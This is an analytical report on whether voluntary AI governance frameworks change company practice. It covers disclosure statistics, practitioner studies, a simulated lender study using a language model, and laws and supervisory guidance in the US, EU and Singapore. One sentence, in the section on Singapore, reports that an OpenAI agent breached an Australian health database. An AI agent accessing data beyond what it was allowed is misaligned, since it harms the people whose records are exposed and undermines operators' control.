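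Twenty-eight percent of companies (836) report an impact assessment. The most common kind, reported by 18% of companies, is the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before a company handles personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. About 300 of the 836 report only other kinds. Because the law requires many companies to do data protection assessments, it would be a mistake to credit them to voluntary AI frameworks.

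An assessment should find where a system could cause harm, and human oversight should put someone in a position to prevent it. But only 28.7% of the companies that report an assessment (about 240) also report an oversight policy. The other 596 don't say who would act on the problems an assessment finds. Even so, companies that report an assessment are nearly five times as likely to report an oversight policy as those that don't.

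Recruitment is a good place to look for a gap between AI safety policy and daily practice, because the risk of discrimination is well known. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO count 447 companies that publicly say they use AI in personnel work. About 33 of them (7.4%) report consulting their diversity staff on AI projects.

Companies offer even less to the people affected by AI. The Brussels Times article on the EU AI Act argues that the law should be judged by whether people can challenge harmful outcomes, not by whether companies mention it. Only 2.3% of companies in the dataset report a way for employees to complain about AI, and most of those rely on several general channels or an ordinary whistleblowing line.

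### Why silence does not prove inaction

AICDI counts only explicit public statements, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". However, Fowler (2026) writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% of companies "do not conduct any impact assessment", although the report she is summarising found only that they do not disclose one.

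She also gives the 18% for data protection assessments as a share of the 836 companies that carry out some assessment, which is very unlikely to be right. The published rates for data protection, privacy, environmental, human rights and ethical assessments add up to about 55%, so if they were shares of those 836 companies, nearly half would have done none of the five. The rates make much more sense as shares of the whole dataset, which is how the report's main text treats them.

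Companies have reasons to publish some practices and not others. Investors ask about board oversight, and annual reports have an obvious place for it, but publishing a test result might help a competitor or a plaintiff. A list of every AI model in use is useful to staff but of little interest to outsiders, and only 2.7% of companies, about 80, report having one. Financial companies make up 31% of that group, or about 25 of the 192 financial companies in the dataset. Bank supervisors in several countries have long expected banks to keep inventories of their models, so the true number of financial companies with one is probably much higher.

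Part of the drop on the ladder may therefore reflect companies publishing less, though it is hard to say how much. The higher rungs involve more detail and more potential embarrassment, so companies probably disclose less about them even when they do the work.

The real numbers could also be lower than these figures, since a company can publish a policy that its staff ignore. According to Hajdari, nearly half of the companies with a human oversight policy have not worked out how it operates in practice, which would leave roughly 200 with a usable procedure. Hajdari describes these policies as requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, but AICDI's category is broader and would include a policy that only requires someone to monitor the system.

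### Companies that cite the EU AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's follow-up analysis compared companies inside and outside the EU. According to Hajdari, it found that companies that cite the Act tend to do the basics well, and that those based outside the EU do better than EU companies on having a clear AI plan, board oversight and openness about the data they use. EU companies are ahead on training. Of these, 49.4% have programmes to reskill their staff or teach them about AI, while the figure is 40.6% for the non-EU group and 31% for the whole dataset.

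The comparison cannot show that engaging with the Act improves a company's practices, even outside the EU, mainly because the companies that cite the Act were different to begin with. Many of those outside the EU are in technology, communications or finance, which are ahead on most of AICDI's measures. Size also matters. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4% report independent AI ethics resources, against 6% of the smallest companies. A large American software company would probably have a board committee on AI even if the Act did not exist.

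Companies' publishing habits could also produce the pattern even if their practices don't differ. A company with a long web page about AI governance has more room to mention both the Act and its board committee.

The training gap is small in absolute terms. About 39 of the roughly 96 non-EU companies (40.6%) have a training programme, and eight or nine more would have closed the gap. If the gap is real, a plausible cause is the Act's duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, in force since February 2025, because an EU company is likely to have more employees covered by the law. The gap would then reflect legal obligation and be little evidence about companies that cite the Act by choice.

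A better comparison would follow the same companies over several years and check whether their practices changed after they first cited the Act. It would also include companies of similar size in the same industry that never cited it. AICDI's first dataset is from a single pilot year, so this comparison will have to wait for later rounds.

Even the companies most engaged with the Act do much worse on more demanding practices. Fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

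### What practitioners say about their work

Interviews can reveal practices that companies never publish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 that questioned or observed practitioners, and excluded papers that only tested a tool or covered only the public sector.

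The review gives the broadest available picture of daily work on AI safety and ethics, but it relies heavily on self-reports. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Just nine studies included participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about companies that follow Singapore's guidance. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for inclusion.

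Studies from before about 2023 often found a gap between companies' AI principles and the work of their technical staff. Many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Others discovered bias "by happenstance" or after someone outside the company complained. In one early study, practitioners said they were instructed to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for harmful bias.

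Later studies describe firmer rules. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Akbar and others describing organisations that had turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some leading firms now check AI tools against risk thresholds before deploying them, and some employees have performance targets that include good documentation.

A few of the studies show the change in more detail:

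- Michael Madaio and colleagues found in 2020 that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. In a 2024 study, Madaio and others watched data scientists and product managers rewrite checklist items and build them into tools they already used.
- Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. They felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, whatever their own experience with it.
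- Jessie Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that specialists in AI fairness had set up dedicated testing processes. But the specialists also complained of unreasonable deadlines, which often left time for only surface-level checks.

Vaast's study is especially useful because most of the apparent trend comes from comparing different people at different companies. Dedicated fairness specialists were rare in 2019, so early researchers mostly interviewed ordinary developers. Later researchers could interview the specialists, who naturally describe more organised testing. The improvement is probably real, since several kinds of study found it, but it may be smaller than it looks.

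In more than 120 of the 161 studies, practitioners said their companies gave safety work too little support compared with building and launching products, a problem that has hardly changed. Leaders resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. The written frameworks also leave the most to the company when it has to move from running a test to acting on a bad result.

A completed fairness test can also reveal little about whether a model is fair. In a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn, one of the reviewers, and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some of them to argue that the model was fair. Studies of finance, human resources and health care found that some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

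It is much less clear how far government frameworks caused the firmer rules. Deng and colleagues write that practitioners are increasingly building frameworks such as the NIST AI RMF into their organisations. They cite two studies, one about conflicts of values between large technology companies and their employees, and the other about designers and transparency standards. Neither seems designed to measure how many companies use NIST's text. Customers, privacy law and public scandals could also have pushed companies towards firmer rules over those years.

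### A simulated lender applies the NIST AI RMF

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find where NIST's framework stops being useful inside an organisation. They gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the text of the framework and had it answer as an employee of a consumer lender; no real company took part.

They varied three things:

- Role: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the system owner who runs the AI system.
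- System: a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, or an assistant built on a language model that helps human underwriters assess applications.
- Problem: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff who had drifted into relying on the system too much.

The model generated five answers for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model then scored all 120 in a separate step. An answer counted as creating "governance value" if the work it described would help the organisation see a problem, decide on it or correct it. To count as reducing risk, it also had to explain how the work would make harm less likely or less severe.

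| Who answered | Answers that created governance value |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |
| All roles | 57 of 120 |

All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into tasks that suited it. Problems arose when the work had to reach someone with the authority to decide, and the decision had to get back to the staff who would carry it out. A system owner might notice that underwriters were approving whatever the assistant suggested and set up a dashboard to track it, but have no power to change how they worked.

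Only 22 answers met the standard for reducing risk, and all of them were among the 57 that created governance value. The scoring model accounted for 17 of the 22 and the underwriting assistant for five. None of the 20 answers about staff relying too much on the assistant met the standard.

If a scoring model treats two groups differently, the lender can measure the gap and adjust the model. But an AI assistant may give accurate summaries and still change which facts underwriters notice or how they justify a refusal. Testing the model alone would miss this problem because it lies partly in how people work.

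None of this shows how often real lenders fail to follow the framework. Each repeated answer is another sample from one language model, so the study's very small p-values are not evidence about companies in general. The study also included no answers written without the framework, so it cannot show whether NIST's text improved anything, since the same model might have suggested the same dashboards without it.

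The result for roles also partly follows from the scoring, because a high score required, among other things, a connection to authority, and executives have more authority by definition. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the executives did not necessarily reason better. They consider the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who could decide what. That may be true, but a real middle manager may have allies, a friendly lawyer or direct access to an executive, none of which appears on an organisation chart.

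The simulation's results are best treated as a hypothesis to test on real teams, which its authors recommend as the next step. The interview studies independently support the part about authority to some extent, since practitioners with good evidence of a problem often could not get their leaders to spend money or time on it.

### Evidence that a rule changed a decision

A delayed launch, a withdrawn product or a redesign after a failed test would be stronger evidence that safety content reaches daily practice than any number of policies. The record would also have to show that the company made the change because of the framework.

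Binding law has clearly changed company practice in some cases. Euronews (2026) reports on a GovAI study of 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026, which found that data protection rules delayed or blocked 11% of advanced releases in Europe compared with the United States. Companies had to change their launch plans, but a delay does not always make a product safer. A company may only be waiting for its lawyers, and users elsewhere still get the model on the original date.

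A regulator can also get results without going to court. After the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a call for evidence, ten leading AI firms committed to improve their data protection (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). It will take time to see whether the firms keep these promises, but they made them to an authority that can investigate and fine them.

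Among voluntary schemes, Singapore's AI Verify pilot is a promising source of evidence about effects on daily practice, because outside firms tested real products. To show that a test affected a product, a record would need to include the bad result, what the company changed, and the result of a second test. Google's case study on computer-using agents, in IMDA's framework for AI agents, includes at least the bad result. Even a complete record would not show whether the company would have run the same test without Singapore's help.

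The stricter safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are probably the best example of a voluntary rule changing a product. But Anthropic wrote that rule itself, so we can't conclude from this case that a government's voluntary framework can do the same. The company's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model is even weaker evidence, because no specific commitment required it.

Voluntary frameworks have probably changed more decisions than outsiders can count, because companies seldom announce products they have cancelled, and a team that fixes a fault early may leave no public trace. A framework that worked very well could therefore look much like one that did nothing. Researchers could learn more by asking companies for records of release decisions, including those in which a team raised a concern and the product went ahead anyway.

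### Ordinary deployers and frontier developers

At companies that mostly use AI made by others, assigning responsibility is the part of the safety content most likely to reach daily practice. Committees and governance teams are common in AICDI's data, and practitioners confirm that more companies have created dedicated jobs. Their power is less certain, since Deng and colleagues report that formal boards for reviewing algorithms remain rare and often lack clear authority.

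Tests carry over less fully into daily practice. They carry over best where privacy law requires an assessment or a large company has specialists to run them. Start-ups struggle more because they have less money and need to launch quickly to stay in business. A deployer may also be unable to test a system thoroughly because the supplier controls the model, while the supplier cannot see the deployer's data. Thresholds are applied mostly when someone senior is willing to accept a delay. Outside verification is rare, with about five companies reporting an independent audit for bias.

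Purchasing may be the most realistic place for these companies to apply a threshold. Some leading firms already include safety criteria when they buy AI. Companies can turn down a supplier's product much more easily than they can cancel their own, because their staff haven't spent years building it.

Frontier developers have more safety content in their written policies. They test their models extensively, many have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, and some let outside organisations evaluate a model before release. Testing seems to carry over best into daily practice. Outside evaluation is less independent than it sounds because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a company that commissions an evaluator also controls the terms. Threshold commitments are the hardest to keep when competitors continue developing their models, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its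 promise to pause.

There is much less independent research on daily practice in these companies. Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of AI, and the reviewers call for new work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Regulators may learn about daily practice before researchers do. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission publishes what it learns, outsiders may be able to see what the companies' tests had found before the incidents and who decided to go ahead.

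## What makes a voluntary framework binding in practice

Companies often cut safety work when it would delay a launch and there is no penalty for doing so. A voluntary framework carries no penalty of its own, but it can become binding in practice when others attach consequences to following or ignoring it. A legislature can shield companies that follow the framework from liability, a bank supervisor can judge a bank less favourably for ignoring it, and a customer can require it in a contract.

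### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent high-risk systems from discriminating unlawfully. As Dhiman notes, the law recognised the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. The company had to discover the violation on its own, for instance through testing or internal review, fix it, and otherwise comply with one of the two texts or an equivalent.

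A legal defence based on complying with a voluntary framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to care about the framework. The company would have to prove that it complied, so its lawyers would want dated test results and the names of the people responsible. A sentence in an annual report would be of little use.

Colorado's defence never took effect. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

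Colorado's replacement AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes a shift from governance programmes and impact assessments to notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, rights to correct data, and meaningful human review. A job applicant rejected with the help of screening software therefore gains a way to challenge the decision, but the employer no longer has a legal reason to test the software beforehand, which NIST's framework and the ISO standard would have helped it do.

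Texas has a similar defence in force under its AI law, House Bill 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the clause, which refers to substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, and a company might even argue that Singapore's Model Framework does.

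The fines are large enough to make the defence worth having. Greenberg Traurig lists $10,000–12,000 for each violation that a company can cure, $80,000–200,000 for each one it cannot, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. Fifty incurable violations would cost a company $4 million to $10 million.

Both law firms read the clause as protecting any company that substantially complies with a recognised framework. But the clause can also be read more narrowly, because it ends with the words "an internal review process" and belongs to a list of ways a defendant might discover its own violation. On this reading, a company that follows NIST's profile is protected only if it also found the violation through its own review. The law is less than a year old, so courts have had little chance to settle the question.

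The defence also protects companies from fairly little. Texas legislators introduced an earlier version of the bill in December 2024 with extensive rules on high-risk systems, then cut it back, according to Tech Policy Press. The remaining bans are mostly on intentional misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company careful enough to follow NIST's profile probably would not do that even without the defence.

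### How Singapore's financial supervisor hardened its guidance

Financial firms have a stronger reason to follow guidance, because their supervisor can inspect them and does so repeatedly. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. It has since moved on to detailed expectations. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives the main dates.

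| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | MAS proposes Guidelines on AI Risk Management |
| 31 January 2026 | The consultation closes |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a practical handbook written with a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management systems begin |
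| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on life cycle controls and on staff and technology begin |

MAS's guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Benicia Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Boards and senior managers should set the institution's appetite for AI risk and make clear who is accountable for what. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether more guidance is needed for AI agents.

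According to Baker McKenzie's more detailed summary of the draft, an institution should keep an accurate inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It should test systems in proportion to that rating, have someone independent review them before deployment, and retire those that exceed its risk tolerance. Retiring systems on this basis comes close to having a threshold that stops deployment, although each institution sets its own tolerance.

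MAS guidelines are not law. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which covers the MAS guidelines on outsourcing and technology, explains that ignoring them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. But MAS can consider non-compliance when it assesses an institution's risk, and can require the institution to fix the problem. In outsourcing cases, it may also contact the institution's home regulator. MAS can also issue binding notices, which are a criminal offence to breach, but it chose not to use one for AI.

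Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) describes the guidelines as expectations that firms "must meet" by October 2027. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the date is wrong for half of the expectations, but many compliance officers will probably treat them this way. A bank needs its supervisor's goodwill for years, and few banks would risk it to avoid keeping an AI inventory.

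### What the MAS guidelines mean for foreign banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management cover branches of foreign banks because these are financial institutions in Singapore. Bird & Bird's *MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that, under the draft, a branch or subsidiary could rely on its group's AI framework if that framework met MAS's expectations.

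Singaporean guidance could spread abroad through banks' global policies. Suppose the guidance calls for independent review before an AI tool is deployed, and a New York bank's global policy does not. The bank can add a review for Singapore only, or change the global policy. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 financial firms in Asia, told the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) that many parent companies develop AI tools and the rules for them centrally. For a bank that works this way, changing the global policy may well be cheaper. The Brussels effect follows the same logic, though it relies on fines rather than a supervisor's opinion of the bank.

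The bank might also find that its global policy already meets the guidelines, and change nothing. ASIFMA's requests would make this more likely. It asked MAS to accept:

- global or regional committees instead of a new one dedicated to AI
- a global inventory, with fewer details for low-risk systems
- a senior risk officer based elsewhere in the region
- a narrower scope for suppliers, limited to AI that an institution buys and excluding AI that a supplier uses to deliver some other service

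MAS seems to have refused the last request. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions are accountable for AI used in the services they receive or provide, including AI that third parties develop or operate.

The draft proposed a 12-month transition, according to Mondaq, but the final version gives institutions 24 months for the life cycle controls. These include testing, human oversight and review before deployment, so the requirements most likely to stop a harmful system take effect last. There is a practical case for this order because a bank cannot test systems it has not yet found. But a bank could spend the first year on inventories and committees without holding back any product.

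Outside finance, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a voluntary framework for AI in June 2024 and began compliance checks on 60 organisations in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) reports that the checks found no breach of the privacy law, but the commissioner still recommended audits, impact assessments and incident plans. An organisation that has just been inspected will probably take such recommendations more seriously than the same advice on a website.

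### American laws that hold developers to their own policies

California, New York and Illinois have taken a different approach with frontier developers, which were already publishing safety policies voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it does not have to follow any particular one.

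A developer could therefore name NIST's framework, explain that it uses only parts of it, and satisfy this provision. But the developer is bound by its own text. If it publicly promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A false statement about whether it follows its own framework can also lead to a penalty.

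Legal enforcement makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a strict threshold creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic already keeps its more ambitious voluntary policy separate from the document that California enforces.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent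 audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, but the audit is easier to pass for a developer that promised little.

### The EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, the voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet binding duties that the EU AI Act had already set. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are brief, and the Code fills in the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

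When the code opened for signature in summer 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. The European Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code, and that it may reduce fines in light of their commitments. Companies that haven't signed can expect more questions. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, which makes its favorable treatment of signatories more valuable.

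The code is probably the strongest example of a voluntary text that binds in practice, since most leading Western developers signed it. Its strength comes from the law behind it. Singapore's framework for generative AI covers some of the same topics, including incident reporting and security, but a developer that ignores it faces no comparable authority.

### Contracts, certificates and insurance

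A contract can bind a company that the regulator does not supervise. Bird & Bird reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expected institutions to check AI suppliers before buying from them, seek contractual protections, and plan for supplier failure. An American software company that sells credit-scoring tools to a Singaporean bank may have no other business in Singapore, and MAS does not supervise it. If the bank insists on test results, notice of changes and the right to audit, the company has to provide them or lose the sale. It may then find it easier to offer the same terms to every bank.

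The wording makes a large difference. Here are three clauses the bank might propose:

| Clause | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The supplier aligns its practices with the NIST AI RMF." | Very little, because NIST leaves the company to choose its own risk tolerance, and a breach would be hard to prove |
| "The supplier will maintain ISO/IEC 42001 certification." | End the contract if the certificate lapses, although a valid one does not show that this tool is safe |
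| "The supplier will test each new version, and the bank may reject it if refusal rates for men and women differ by more than three percentage points." | Reject a particular version because of a particular result |

Only the last clause sets a threshold that stops deployment. It is also the hardest to negotiate, because the two sides have to agree on a number and none of the voluntary frameworks provides one.

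Contracts can shift costs as well as set standards. A supplier might agree to pay any penalty the bank incurs, which would give the bank less reason to check the tool. According to another Mondaq article, Colorado's new law limits this by voiding terms that indemnify a party for its own violations.

Most contracts are private, so it is hard to say how common such terms are. Dhiman writes that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST AI RMF as an expected baseline, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has become the usual way to certify AI governance. Several large suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic, have announced certificates for some of their services. Yet only about 1% of the companies in the AICDI dataset name an ISO/IEC standard on AI. Certification therefore seems to be spreading first among suppliers whose customers ask for it, while remaining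 rare among companies overall.

Insurers could have a similar influence by charging less to companies that follow a recognised framework, but there is little public evidence that they routinely do. Some American insurers instead sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because the company would bear the loss itself, but does not steer it towards any framework. To set a discount, an insurer would need data on whether certified companies cause fewer losses, and ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old.

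### Singapore's review of its safeguards

Singapore's ministers have begun to speak differently about regulation. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe, and wrote that AI will in time need "similar set-ups". CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that she told Parliament on 6 October that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

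Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, answered questions in Parliament on 7 October, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database. He said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to AI agents and that the government was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen" them, Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*. Tan Kiat How also said that sectoral regulators already work with operators of critical information infrastructure on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not".

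Neither minister announced a bill, and Teo said that safeguards for AI need more research and testing first. Aviation is still a demanding comparison, because an airline may not fly a new type of aircraft until an outside authority has certified that it meets a required threshold. None of Singapore's AI frameworks comes close to requiring this. If the government meant only that AI needs many technical standards, it has already started work on them. In April, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, put forward an international standard for testing generative AI, known as ISO/IEC 42119-8.

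A sector-by-sector approach seems the most likely result. MAS has shown how a regulator can raise expectations without new legislation, and health or transport regulators could do the same. A general law would be a bigger change from the "very light touch" that Gan Kim Yong has described.

### Does soft law prepare the way for hard law or delay it?

Supporters of soft law argue that it gives officials time to learn which provisions work, and companies time to hire people who know how to follow them, before anything becomes compulsory. SB 53 is good evidence for this, because legislators required a practice that developers had already tried. Support also comes from the EU, which postponed the high-risk duties in its binding law partly because the voluntary technical standards that would make them usable were not ready.

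The MAS guidelines only partly support the argument. They build on the 2018 principles, and the handbook gives firms a way to follow them. But the guidelines came eight years after the principles, the last expectations begin ten years after the principles, and MAS still has not made any of this legally binding. Whether this was preparation or delay depends on how much harm an earlier rule would have prevented, which nobody has measured.

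Critics reply that a voluntary framework gives governments something to point to when people ask for a law, and gives companies an argument against one. There is some evidence of both in Singapore. Tan Kiat How's first answer to a question about AI agents was that existing guidance applies. ASIFMA asked MAS to rely on its existing frameworks and those that global banks already have, and to create new structures only where absolutely necessary. MAS issued its guidelines anyway, so the argument at most softened them.

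Texas looks more like a case of a voluntary framework replacing binding rules. Legislators removed the extensive rules on high-risk systems, and the law they passed offers companies a defence based on NIST's voluntary profile. The profile may have made it easier to drop the rules, but the same legislators might have dropped them if NIST had published nothing. Colorado is a poor example for either side, because its binding law had voluntary frameworks built into it, and a lawsuit and a repeal still stopped it before it took effect.

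South Korea published voluntary ethics standards in 2020 and has had a binding AI law in force since January 2026, which is evidence against the view that voluntary guidance generally blocks legislation. Singapore and Hong Kong have similar guidance but no such law. With so few cases, differences in politics and industry could easily explain which of them legislated.

Soft law probably prepares companies and legislators for some kinds of rules much better than for others. Duties to publish a policy, keep an inventory or name a responsible person have moved from voluntary texts into law and supervision, and many companies were already doing these things. Rules that could stop a product have made less progress. MAS scheduled its life cycle controls last, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination. This pattern suggests that years of writing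 policies and filling in inventories voluntarily have done little to make companies or legislators more willing to accept such rules. It does not show that soft law caused the delay, because costly rules would meet resistance even if no voluntary framework existed.
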